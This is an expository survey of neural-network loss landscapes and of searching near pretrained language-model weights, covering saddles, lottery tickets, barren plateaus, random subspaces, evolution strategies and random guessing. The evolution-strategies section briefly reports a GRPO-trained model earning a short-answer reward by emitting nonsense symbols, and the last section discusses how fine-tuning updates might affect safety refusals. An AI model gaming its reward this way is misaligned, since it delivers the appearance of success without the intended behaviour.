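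A loss function can have an enormous number of minima even if they are a tiny fraction of its stationary points. Suppose the loss is a sum of 100 functions, one for each weight, and each has two valleys with a peak between them. Of the 3^100 stationary points, only about one in 4 × 10^17 is a minimum, but that is still 2^100, or about 10^30, minima. Gradient descent from a random start will almost certainly end in one of them. If each function has one valley with a loss of 0 and an equally wide one with a loss of 1, the search typically ends with about half the weights in the higher valley. So the share of stationary points that are minima doesn't determine where gradient descent will stop.

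Random landscapes can have many minima or none, depending on how they are generated. *Superposition of plane waves in high spatial dimensions* (2024) studies a landscape made of many random waves and finds that the average number of minima grows exponentially with the dimension. *On the number of minima of a random polynomial* proves that most random polynomials of reasonable degree have only saddle points. The number of isolated stationary points of a polynomial of fixed degree in d variables grows at most exponentially with d, but the chance that all the curvatures at such a point are positive, as a minimum requires, shrinks much faster, like e^(−cd²) for some constant c.

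### Saddles and bad minima in neural networks

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) made the idea that saddles matter more than minima well known among machine-learning researchers. It built on Bray and Dean's result that in a random Gaussian landscape, the error at a stationary point is closely related to the fraction of directions that curve downwards. In such a landscape, stationary points with a high error are almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima have an error close to the lowest possible.

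Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found stationary points using Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. As in the theory, points with higher errors had more directions of negative curvature. This was the first such test on neural networks, but it is weak evidence about large models. Gradient descent may also never go near the points that Newton's method found.

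They also found many curvatures close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat around these points. When gradient descent moves away from a saddle along a downward-curving direction, its distance from the saddle grows by a fixed percentage per step. If it starts a millionth of a unit away and the distance grows by 1 percent per step, it takes about 1,400 steps to get one unit away. At 0.01 percent per step, it takes about 138,000. In 2017, Simon Du and colleagues constructed functions where gradient descent passes so many saddles that it takes exponential time, and showed that adding a little random noise to the steps avoids this.

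Neural networks of any size have bad local minima. For example, suppose every hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs zero on all the training examples. The network then makes the same prediction for every example, and small changes to the hidden weights leave the units' outputs at zero. If that prediction is the best possible constant, no small change to the network's weights can lower the loss. However, a wide network with ordinary random starting weights is very unlikely to start in this state.

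*The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) lists many proofs of less obvious cases. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network of the same size. They proved in 2018 that bad minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, however many inputs there are. In their experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in one, but adding one or two units made this much rarer.

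### Paths between solutions

Good solutions in large networks are often connected by paths of low loss. In 2018, Felix Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of this kind between pairs of separately trained image classifiers. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss.

We can see why in a model with two weights whose product should be 4. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) are both exact solutions. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are 2.5 and their product is 6.25 instead of 4. But if we increase the first weight and shrink the second so that the product stays at 4, we can move from one solution to the other without error at any point along the way.

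We would expect these paths if the solution set has many dimensions, in which case gradient descent doesn't have to find one particular point. However, the paths connect solutions that training has already found, so they are little evidence of how easily training reaches a solution from a random start.

### Testing the lottery explanation

Wide networks are usually easier to train than narrow ones, even when a narrow one could do the task. A popular explanation comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who in 2019 trained large networks, removed most of the weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. These small subnetworks, which they called "winning tickets", could often be trained alone to the accuracy of the full network. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that large networks train well because they contain more possible tickets.

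If this explanation is right, training a wide network is like running many small searches at once, and one good subnetwork should be enough. Martinelli and colleagues tested this with a "teacher" network of four hidden neurons and "student" networks that learned to reproduce its outputs. Of 100 students with four neurons and random starting weights, seven reached essentially zero error, and their starting weights were the winning tickets.

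They then put each ticket into a larger network by adding one, two or three neurons with random weights, repeating this 30 times for each size. With one extra neuron, only about 65 percent of the networks succeeded. An extra neuron changes the network's output, which changes the gradients of the original four neurons and can lead them to a different result. To reproduce the teacher using the ticket, training also has to cancel or remove the extra neuron's effect.

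The result is less clear for a more realistic network. Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and restored some of the removed connections. When they chose the new weights to disrupt the ticket's first training step as much as possible, accuracy usually fell. When they chose the new weights at random, the network did at least as well as the ticket alone. The first outcome proves that a winning ticket doesn't guarantee success, but the second is more relevant to ordinary training, where weights aren't chosen to be disruptive.

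They also measured how quickly failures become rarer as networks get wider, using 4,000 students at each width from four to seven neurons. A seven-neuron network contains 35 different groups of four. If each group were an independent ticket, the network would fail only if all 35 did. The table shows what this would imply if half of all four-neuron networks failed, and does the same for two milder ways of counting tickets that Martinelli and colleagues considered.

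| Neurons | Groups of four | Failure rate if all groups are independent | If only groups with no shared neurons count | If each neuron succeeds independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 42% | 18% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.003% | 35% | 6% |
| 7 | 35 | 1 in 34 billion | 30% | 1.5% |

A second separate group of four requires eight neurons in total, so the second-last column spreads the benefit evenly between widths. In the last column, the network succeeds if at least four of its neurons each learn something useful.

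The measured failure rates fell far more slowly than they would if the groups were independent. This is unsurprising, because the groups share neurons, and even groups with no neurons in common affect each other's gradients. But the measured rates lay between those predicted from the two milder counts. So the experiment rules out the version of the lottery in which every subnetwork is a separate ticket, but a version based on individual neurons could still be roughly right.

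### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss landscape. It starts from a theorem that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari published in 2000. Suppose a small network is at a local minimum. If we copy one of its neurons and divide the original's outgoing weight between the two copies, the wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is still zero, so the old minimum is still a stationary point.

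It may no longer be a minimum, though, because the two copies can now move apart. If they have equal outgoing weights and their incoming weights move by the same small amount in opposite directions, the first-order effects on the output cancel, leaving a small second-order change that the original neuron couldn't produce. If this change reduces the error, the loss curves downwards in that direction and gradient descent can escape. If it increases the error, giving one copy a negative outgoing weight and the other a larger positive one reverses the sign of the change. Some ways of dividing the outgoing weight therefore lead to a saddle, while others may still leave the network at a flat local minimum.

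Martinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a three-neuron network that got stuck while learning from a four-neuron teacher. They returned to its starting weights, split one neuron into two nearly identical copies, and trained again. The larger network followed almost the same route and slowed down near the old minimum. Then the copies separated, and the network matched the teacher.

Extra dimensions don't always lead to the best solution. In a second example, a network that grew from four neurons to five escaped from one local minimum and ended in another with a lower loss. In a larger test, 50 student networks at each of several widths were trained to imitate a 30-neuron teacher network that classifies handwritten digits. When the students were only slightly wider than the teacher, most ended with a fairly high loss and a few with a low one. As the students got wider, low losses became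 more common.

Martinelli and colleagues also cite Berfin Şimşek and colleagues, who counted the sets of stationary points that come from copying neurons. Once a network is about 1.5 times as wide as it needs to be, the sets of perfect solutions outnumber the sets of saddles inherited from narrower networks. This is suggestive, but like other counting arguments, it leaves out the volume of starting points that lead to a solution. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that this volume also affects the chance of reaching one.

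This explanation gives the popular claim about high dimensions a better foundation than the assumption that curvatures have random signs. Widening a network can turn its bad minima into saddles because of how its neurons combine. Adding 1,000 weights that have no effect on the output would also add 1,000 dimensions, but none of them would provide a way to lower the loss. The theory only covers reaching a low training loss, so it doesn't explain why the resulting network works on new examples.

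### Rare clusters in the binary perceptron

Gradient descent and similar methods may also find solutions that are very unusual among all solutions. The clearest example is the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights are each +1 or −1. It must give the right yes-or-no answer for every example in a set of random examples.

With 1,000 binary weights, there are 2^1000 possible settings. Each example rules out half of the remaining settings on average, so after 500 examples the expected number of solutions is 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150. That is still only about one in every 3 × 10^150 settings, so blind search has almost no chance of finding one.

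In 2014, Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima used methods from statistical physics to calculate that typical solutions are isolated. Getting from one to the nearest other solution requires changing a fixed fraction of all the weights at once. Later proofs confirmed this for a closely related version of the problem. This seems to imply that no local search could succeed, since nothing near a typical solution indicates that the solution is there.

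Yet simple algorithms do find solutions when there are not too many examples per weight. They often keep a hidden number for each weight, change it gradually, and use only its sign as the weight. Carlo Baldassi and colleagues explained this success in 2015 by calculating that there are also dense clusters, where each solution has a great many others nearby. These clusters contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, but the algorithms end up in them. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly later proved that such a cluster exists when there are few enough examples per weight, and that an efficient algorithm can find it.

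A solution drawn uniformly at random would almost certainly be isolated, so the typical solution is a poor guide to what a search will find. A search's success depends more on whether some region is wide enough for it to enter, even if that region contains only a small share of the solutions.

Physicists have extended this analysis to simple models of networks with more weights than they need. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes one where the first layer has fixed random weights and the second has weights of +1 or −1. Baldassi and colleagues have found that in networks with binary weights, solutions first appear when there are just enough weights to fit the data, but these solutions are isolated and hard to find. Dense regions of solutions appear only with more weights, roughly where the algorithms begin to succeed. It is less clear how much of this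 applies to ordinary networks, whose weights can vary continuously.

### Barren plateaus

Gradient descent can also fail because the landscape is too flat. This happens with parity functions, where partly correct answers produce almost no gradient to follow. Another example comes from quantum computing, where researchers train circuits by adjusting the settings of their gates, much as they adjust the weights of a neural network.

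Describing the state of a quantum computer with n qubits takes 2^n complex numbers. Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that if a circuit is sufficiently random, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter averages zero and its variance shrinks exponentially with n. They called the resulting flat regions barren plateaus. Concentration of measure causes them by making the loss nearly the same for almost every state.

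If the variance is about 2^(−n), a typical slope with 50 qubits is about 3 × 10^(−8). A quantum computer estimates slopes by averaging repeated measurements. By the Monte Carlo error formula, detecting a slope this small would take around 10^15 measurements for a single step. Comparing the loss at nearby points instead of calculating slopes doesn't help, because the differences are just as small.

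The guarantee for gradient descent still holds on a barren plateau, but it is useless because the slope is already below any practical ε at the start. The problem grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so even a circuit with only a few adjustable settings can have it. Researchers can avoid it by using some shallow circuits whose loss depends on only a few qubits at a time, or by starting close to a good solution.

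### Solutions that are too far away

Training can be slow even without bad minima or plateaus if the weights have to move very far. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses a mean-field description, in which the network's output is an average over its neurons and training changes the distribution of their weights. The steps are infinitely small, so training time replaces the number of steps.

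Suppose the target function has d inputs and r continuous derivatives, where r is less than d/2. Na and Yang prove that for some such functions, the average squared error can't keep falling faster than t^(−4r/(d−2r)), where t is the training time. With 100 inputs and one derivative, halving the error at this rate multiplies the training time by about 24 million. With two derivatives the factor is about 4,000, and with ten it is only four. *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2020) had already proved a similar result for Lipschitz functions.

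The proof uses the fact that the average squared weight grows at most in proportion to training time. The hard functions lie outside Barron's class, so a network can approximate them closely only if its weights become very large. The resulting bound holds for any number of neurons and training examples.

The theorem applies to the worst functions, and its proof shows that such functions exist but doesn't give an example. Na and Yang leave open whether the bound also holds for faster variants of gradient descent, and their result doesn't cover deep networks.

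## Searching near the weights of a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already do much of what a new task needs, so good solutions may be close by. Researchers have recently searched near these weights by training only 13 numbers, by taking steps in almost entirely random directions, and by guessing. None of these methods should work if the difficulty of a search depended only on the number of weights.

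### Training in a random slice

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, and its task is to make the first group add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. There are ten equations, so the exact solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, used this example to introduce a way of measuring how much of a parameter space training needs. They drew random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, kept both fixed, and trained only the d numbers z in θ = θ₀ + Pz. This confines training to a d-dimensional slice through the starting point. When d is 10, the ten equations have ten unknowns and almost always have a solution, but when d is 9 they almost never do.

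The same thing happens in ordinary space, where a random line usually meets a flat sheet if both extend far enough, but two random lines usually miss each other. In D dimensions, a random d-dimensional flat slice almost always meets an s-dimensional flat solution set if d + s is at least D. Blind search would never hit the exact solutions in the example because they have zero volume, but a ten-dimensional slice almost always meets them. Ten dimensions would still be enough with a billion weights, as long as there were only ten equations.

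However, the meeting point may be far away. With a billion weights, ten equations and a slice of 20 dimensions, it is typically about 10,000 times as far from the start as the nearest solution. This distance doesn't matter if the solution set is perfectly flat, but a neural network's solution set may bend well before that point. The flat example therefore shows why a small slice could work, but we need experiments to find out whether it does.

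Li and colleagues trained a network with 199,210 weights to classify MNIST digits. Training within a random slice of about 750 dimensions was enough to reach 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary training. They then compared 20 networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the number of dimensions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33. They concluded that each extra weight mostly adds another dimension to the solution set. This is convincing for these networks at the 90 percent target, but matching ordinary training completely sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as there were weights.

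(Li and colleagues call the number of dimensions needed the "intrinsic dimension" of the problem. It measures how many conditions the weights must meet, so a large solution set has a small intrinsic dimension in this sense.)

In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models. By training only 200 numbers, they got RoBERTa to 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance at recognizing whether two sentences mean the same thing. This target is again fairly easy to reach, because always answering "yes" is right about two thirds of the time on that test. They also found that larger pretrained models tended to need fewer dimensions.

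### How large the slice has to be

Training only has to reach a low enough loss, so the target is usually a region with some thickness. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) studies when a random slice meets such a region. If the region is convex, the chance that the slice meets it rises from near 0 to near 1 around a particular slice dimension, which depends on the set of directions that lead from the starting point to the region.

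If the good settings form a ball whose radius is a tenth of its distance from the starting weights, a slice needs about 99 percent of all the dimensions to reach it. If they form a region that is narrow in k directions and wide in all the others, a slice needs at most about k dimensions, however many weights the model has.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into a prediction for a loss with curvatures λᵢ along perpendicular directions. For a d-dimensional slice, they find the cutoff κ for which Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = d. Each direction adds almost one to this sum if its curvature is far above κ, and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. If the solution is a distance Δᵢ away along direction i, the excess loss at the best point in the slice is about half of Σ κλᵢΔᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ).

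When k directions have equal curvature and the rest are flat, the formula gives 1 − d/k as the fraction of the original excess loss that remains in a slice of d dimensions. With k = 128, removing 90 percent of the excess loss should therefore take 115.2 dimensions. In simulations, half of the random slices succeeded at about 114.4 dimensions, whether the full space had 1,024 or 16,384 dimensions.

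The direction to the solution matters as well as the distance. When Cheng and colleagues kept the curvatures and distance fixed but turned the solution towards the most curved direction, the number of dimensions needed changed by a factor of up to 37. Their formula was off by at most 5.4 percent across 30 such cases. For a trained network with 6,634 weights, it predicted 1,480 dimensions, against 1,478 measured in a quadratic approximation of the loss. But they calculated these predictions from the distance and direction to a solution that full training had already found. A practitioner would have to estimate both. Training the same network in random 939-dimensional slices reached the target half of the time, under a different criterion for success.

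The required size also depends heavily on the target performance. A vision model with 1.8 million weights needed a slice of about 400 to 600 dimensions for CIFAR-10, but the fully trained model that set the target was only 36 percent accurate. For a network with 11.2 million weights, about 6,000 dimensions were enough at first. When the researchers trained the comparison network better, none of the slices in the original test could match its loss. In a later test, a slice of about a million dimensions matched full training at 90 percent accuracy, so the 6,000 figure depended as much on the weak target as on the network.

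The only pretrained language model Cheng and colleagues tested was bert-tiny, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Fine-tuning needed 1,792 dimensions, compared with the model's 413,314 adjustable weights, and they warn against generalizing from this result to large models.

### Thirteen trained numbers

A much larger model can apparently learn with far fewer adjustable numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level math problems. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95 percent, and training just one added about 4 points.

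Their slice is only partly random. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. For each matrix, Morris and colleagues find the two input patterns that it amplifies most and the output patterns they produce. They then change the matrix slightly by recombining these patterns using fixed random numbers. The trained numbers set the strength of these changes, and many matrices share the same trained number. The slice therefore contains information from pretraining, so the theory for random slices doesn't directly apply to it.

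Thirteen dimensions are still too many for Bellman's grids, since ten values for each number would give 10 trillion settings. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, it scored only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. They suggest that imitation uses up capacity on details of wording that don't affect whether an answer is right.

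The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The measured improvement also depends on the test setup. Elsewhere in the paper, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score only from 88.2 to 91.8 percent. Harder problems are better evidence of a real improvement. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

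Llama models needed roughly ten times as many fine-tuned parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer fine-tuned parameters to get close to their best performance. This may be because pretraining a larger model leaves less for fine-tuning to change, but the tests covered only mathematics.

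### Thirty perturbations for billions of weights

Evolution strategies search all the weights at once, using only scores. The version in recent work on language models starts from the current weights θ and draws N perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N, each with an independent standard Gaussian number for every weight. It scores the model at each θ + σεᵢ and converts each score to Zᵢ, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average. It adds (α/N)·ΣZᵢεᵢ to θ, which moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

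To see why this looks hopeless with billions of weights, suppose the score is a linear function near θ. Only the part of each perturbation along the gradient, uᵢ, affects its score, and Zᵢ is about equal to uᵢ. Since uᵢ² averages 1, the step moves about α along the gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it moves by α times the average of N random products, typically about α/√N in total. By Pythagoras's theorem, the combined length of these random movements is about α√((d − 1)/N).

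In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the random part of each step is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Making the two equally long would take 7 billion perturbations per step. Repeating the step helps, because useful movements in a constant direction add up while random ones partly cancel. But after 500 steps, the random part of the total movement would still be nearly 700 times as long as the useful part.

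Researchers had therefore mostly used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million weights, often with 10,000 or more perturbations per step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025) tried 30 perturbations per step on language models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods.

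| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods used the same number of puzzle attempts. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning settings separately for each model but kept the same settings for every evolution-strategies run, so the comparison does not seem biased in favor of evolution strategies. In a second test, they rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes earned the reward by producing nonsense symbols, unless they added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model.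 This did not happen with evolution strategies, even without a penalty.

These results rule out the prediction that 30 perturbations are too few for a model with billions of weights. They don't show that evolution strategies are better in general, since Countdown is only one kind of puzzle.

### Flat directions and few curved ones

A mostly random step can work if its random part lowers the score only slightly. In Dailey and colleagues' quadratic model, the random part lowers the score by about α²/(2N) times the sum of the downward curvatures over all directions. If 100 directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat, the sum is 100 whether the model has 1,000 weights or 7 billion. If every direction had curvature 1, the sum would equal the number of weights, and N would have to grow in proportion to keep the drop in score constant.

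In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that language models are close to the first case. They hypothesize that a few strongly curved directions control most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to the number of weights. Many different perturbations can then have a similar effect, because they differ mainly in directions that barely change performance.

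To test this, they drew 240 perturbations for each of several Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and measured how much the best of N perturbations improved the score. On three tasks, the gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 perturbations, and larger models did not need more. This is good evidence against the idea that only one rare direction leads to improvement.

The leveling off of the gains is much weaker evidence for a small number of curved directions. On a perfectly linear slope, half of all perturbations improve the score in any number of dimensions, and their effects follow a bell curve. The best of 30 draws from that curve is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is about 2.25. So the gains would level off in much the same way without any curvature, however many weights affect the score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that taking the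 best of N draws generally has diminishing returns, and they did not measure the curvatures directly.

Liang and colleagues also found that, with both GRPO and evolution strategies, the training score often rises, peaks and then falls if the settings stay fixed. A few strongly curved directions could explain this. Training quickly makes most of the available progress along them, while random movement in the many slightly curved directions keeps accumulating and eventually lowers the score by more than further progress raises it. A simulation with 16 strongly curved directions out of 128 reproduces the pattern, but they note that other features of a landscape could also contribute.

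### How the reward limits small populations

The number of perturbations needed, N, also depends on how they are scored. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare rewards based only on whether answers are right with cross-entropy, which uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training can succeed with N = 1 using cross-entropy, but often needs about 30 with right-or-wrong rewards.

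Two perturbed models often get the same number of answers right, and such a tie gives no information about which direction is better. If each model has an independent 90 percent chance of answering a single problem correctly, for example, they tie 82 percent of the time. Cho and Han derive the probability of a tie from the model's accuracy, the number of problems and how strongly the answers are correlated. Across 12 setups, their formula was off by an average of 0.02. For models that were already fairly capable, ties were not the main obstacle.

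Converting scores to standard deviations was the bigger problem. With only two scores, the higher always becomes +1 and the lower −1, so a difference of a single lucky answer can cause as large a step as a real difference. When Cho and Han removed the conversion, training with N = 2 improved performance on GSM8K and on a question-classification task, where it had previously failed.

So the need for 30 perturbations may sometimes come from the implementation rather than the landscape. This makes it even clearer that the number of weights doesn't determine how many perturbations are needed, but it doesn't explain why moving the weights randomly does so little harm. Cho and Han caution that N = 2 isn't always enough.

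### Progress when every perturbed model is worse

Dailey and colleagues found that early in training, some of the 30 perturbed models are better than the current one. Moving towards those models could explain the early improvement in Qiu and colleagues' results, but not the later improvement. When Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, the model kept improving even after nearly all the perturbed models at each step were worse than it. The same thing happened with another language model and with a small image classifier that they trained from random weights.

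This is possible because the perturbations all have nearly the same length, as random Gaussian points in many dimensions do. Curvature therefore lowers their scores by similar amounts, while the slope still leaves some scores higher than others. Standardizing the scores subtracts this shared drop, so the remaining differences mostly reflect the slope.

Averaging then makes the step much shorter than the perturbations. With Dailey and colleagues' settings of N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, a step is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation, and it loses about 120 times less accuracy to curvature because that loss depends on the square of the length. Suppose curvature lowers each perturbed model's accuracy by 12 points, and the slope typically raises or lowers it by 1 point. All 30 models score well below the current one, but if nothing else affects the scores, the step gains about 0.5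 points from the slope and loses only 0.1 to curvature.

Smaller perturbations would avoid the 12-point loss, and Dailey and colleagues confirmed that more of the resulting models beat the current one. But training made less progress with them. Accuracy changes in small, irregular jumps as the weights move, and with tiny perturbations these jumps hide the effect of the slope. Larger perturbations make the slope easier to detect, until curvature distorts the ranking. To check that the ranking stays informative, the researchers tested 300 directions at several distances. Directions that scored relatively well at one distance generally did so at others, even where every perturbed model was worse than the current one.

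They also tried moving a short distance towards only the best of the 30 perturbations. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. When they varied N, the gain from a single step stopped growing at about 30 perturbations, which fits the theory that more averaging doesn't help once the random part does little harm.

Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm in optimization, which seems too strong, because the useful part of the step is still an estimate of the gradient, and researchers have studied gradient estimates from random perturbations for decades. The surprising discovery is that such a poor estimate is good enough, because the model still works after so much movement in irrelevant directions.

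Their results also imply a minimum number of curved directions. If only one direction were curved, some random perturbations would barely move along it and lose almost nothing. In the quadratic model, the current model can lead the average perturbed model by at most √(r/2) standard deviations, where r is the effective number of curved directions. A lead of four standard deviations requires r to be at least 32. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' hypothesis, since 32 or even a million is very few compared with 7 billion.

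### Guessing around pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change to a pretrained model's weights improves it. They defined the solution density δ(m) as the probability that s(θ + ε) is at least s(θ) + m, where s is the score on a task, θ is the pretrained weights, ε is the random change and m is the required improvement. The reference distribution for ε is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for each weight.

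The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose steadily with model size for several values of the improvement m, including 5 percent. Most perturbations made the small models worse, while the large ones had many better settings nearby. If volume in parameter space were all that mattered, adding billions of dimensions should have made these settings harder to find.

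The linear case suggests why a high density is possible. If the effects of perturbations follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, only about 0.6 percent improve the score by at least 5 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about 16 percent do. These percentages don't depend directly on the number of weights. So a larger model could have a higher density because perturbations change its behavior in more useful ways, or because they do less damage.

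Pretraining minimizes the average loss over many tasks, so a small change to the weights can still lower the loss on one of them. Suppose one task has the loss (w − 1)² and another has (w + 1)². The average is lowest at w = 0, but moving to w = 0.1 lowers the first loss from 1 to 0.81 and raises the second to 1.21. Gan and Isola found a similar tradeoff when they tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The perturbations that helped most on one task often hurt performance on others, and the rankings of perturbations on different tasks became less correlated as models got larger.

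A much smaller experiment suggests that varied pretraining matters. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then looked for weight perturbations that improved its continuation of one particular line. Without pretraining, small perturbations hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the perturbed networks made varied predictions, and some predicted the line much better than the original network did.

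### Choosing 50 models from 5,000 guesses

Gan and Isola then used guessing as a training method, which they call RandOpt. It draws N perturbations of the pretrained weights, scores each on a small set of training problems, and keeps the best K. For a new problem, the K models vote on the answer. In the main tests, N was 5,000 and K was 50. If one perturbation in a hundred is good, 5,000 draws should produce about 50 good models.

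Given the same amount of training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. It can also be fast, because all the guesses can run at once. With Olmo-3-7B on 200 processors, it ran 2,000 guesses in 3.2 minutes and reached 70 percent on Countdown.

But voting accounts for much of this success. RandOpt did considerably worse with a single model than with 50, and voting also improves the other methods. Evolution strategies raised the smallest Qwen model to 42.6 percent on GSM8K with one answer per problem and 61.2 percent with 50. On Countdown, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79 percent with voting after 500 steps. Comparing RandOpt with 50 votes to PPO or GRPO with one answer is therefore not a fair test of the training methods, although Gan and Isola also report comparisons in which PPO and GRPO use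 voting.

Training one model to imitate the successful answers of the other 50 reduced the computing needed for voting. On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 58.8 percent before training. Voting raised this to 76.4 percent, and the single imitating model scored 74.9 percent. Imitation took about 2 percent as much computing as the guessing. The final model also learned by following gradients, so its accuracy doesn't show that a single random guess would have been as good.

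Some of the improvement comes from putting answers in the right format. In a run with 3,000 guesses on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, RandOpt reached 86.7 percent on GSM8K. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Problems that the original model had answered correctly and RandOpt got wrong made up only 0.7 percent of the test.

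The 12.3-point gain suggests that guessing can improve more than formatting, but it is the difference between a vote of 50 models and one answer from the original, so some of it may come from voting instead of better weights. The scores also imply that the original model got only about 56 percent under strict marking, while Gan and Isola list it at 79.8 percent in another experiment. As with the 13 trained numbers, the test setup can greatly change the apparent gain.

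Guessing failed where the density was low. It achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining, whatever their size. It failed to improve GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights and helped the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model only slightly. The benefit grew rapidly from about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the larger models did better without guessing. Nearby improvements therefore seem to require a model that is already capable but still has room to improve on the task.

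### Why improving perturbations disappear

Gan and Isola's result is compatible with Dailey and colleagues' finding that perturbed models are almost always worse, because Gan and Isola measured the density around the original pretrained weights, while Dailey and colleagues followed it during fine-tuning. At the start of fine-tuning, a substantial share of Dailey and colleagues' perturbed models also beat the current one.

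For the pretrained Qwen model, larger perturbations barely changed the average score but made the scores more varied, which left many perturbed models scoring higher than the original. After 100 steps of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. After 500 steps on Sudoku, models perturbed by the usual amount scored several standard deviations below the current model. By then, training had already made much of the improvement available nearby, and most random changes lowered the score.

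The target also changes, because each perturbed model has to beat the current one. Late in training, a perturbed model could be worse than its parent and still much better than the original pretrained model. The parent's neighbourhood could therefore have a near-zero density of models that beat the current score and a high density of models that beat the original score.

This explains why evolution strategies can keep improving a model after guessing stops working. Guessing needs at least one draw that is better than the current model, while evolution strategies only need the scores to differ in a useful way. Each additional guess also helps less. On a linear slope, the best of 30 perturbations is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 5,000 only about 3.7. Gan and Isola found that the gains from additional guesses levelled off, and suggest that further improvement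 may require moving beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

### Random updates and safety

The same geometry suggests that fine-tuning should rarely damage a model's safety training. If refusing dangerous requests depends on 1,000 directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random update has only about 0.04 percent of its length in those directions, since √(1,000/7,000,000,000) is about 0.0004. A small random update should therefore hardly change the model's refusals.

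Even for random updates, this argument depends on keeping the update's length fixed. If every weight gets noise of the same size, as in evolution strategies, the update gets longer as the model grows, but the movement in each safety-relevant direction stays the same. Gan and Isola's perturbations often improved one ability while damaging another, so such noise can have noticeable effects.

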